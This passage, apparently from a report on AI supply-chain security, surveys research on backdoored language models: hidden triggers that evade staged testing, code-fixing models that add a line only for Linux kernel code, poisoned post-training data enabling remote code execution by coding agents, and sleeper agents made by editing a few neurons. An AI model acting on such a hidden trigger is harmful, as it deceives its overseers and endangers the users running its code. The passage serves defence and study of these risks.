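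Testing after every training stage is the weakest of the usual recommendations when the trigger is unknown. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. A clean result after supervised fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the tests didn't include the trigger, and Sanderson and colleagues showed that poison with no visible effect after one stage can matter in the next. These tests are still worth running with suspect phrases from the data, and they catch more obvious damage, such as a model that stops refusing altogether.

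The trigger may be the context of the task rather than a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that correctly repair security flaws in code from any project, but add one extra line when the code belongs to the Linux kernel. In this demonstration, the line only prints a message. The models recognise the kernel by its file paths and coding style, so searching the training data for a repeated secret word would find nothing.

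### Demonstrations and real incidents

In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) in post-training, the phase that includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They focus on coding agents, which can run commands as well as write text, and explain how this poisoning can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer. The consequences are more direct than when a chat model stops refusing, because no person has to read the answer and act on it.

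*Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, from the software company ServiceNow, similarly reports that its researchers could easily plant hidden backdoors in agents. One route it considers is adding poisoned examples to a trusted open-source dataset. Hu and colleagues demonstrated a comparable danger from poisoned pretraining text. Researchers built all of these attacks themselves, so their work shows that such attacks are feasible, but not that criminals use them.

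Criminals do use the same supply routes for ordinary malware. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, contained code that stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub. "Poisoned" in the headline refers to this malicious code, and no model was trained on it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious files that security researchers found on public model hubs. These files run an attacker's code when someone loads the model. Safer file formats and scanners address that danger, but they do not examine how a model behaves when it runs, so they would miss a learned backdoor.

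Downloaded models are a fifth route for poisoning, in addition to the four suppliers of data. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on the hub Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone had altered their weights to remove refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. A jailbreak trigger would add little to such a model, because its users have already accepted that it complies with harmful requests, but a hidden instruction to insert insecure code could harm them in a way they haven't accepted.

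Someone who controls a model's weights can create a sleeper agent without poisoning the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes doing this to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and reports that frontier AI agents can detect such edits. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that the company had not yet seen anyone use the technique outside research. This offers some reassurance about weight editing, but not about falsified labels, which leave no edited neurons to compare with an original.
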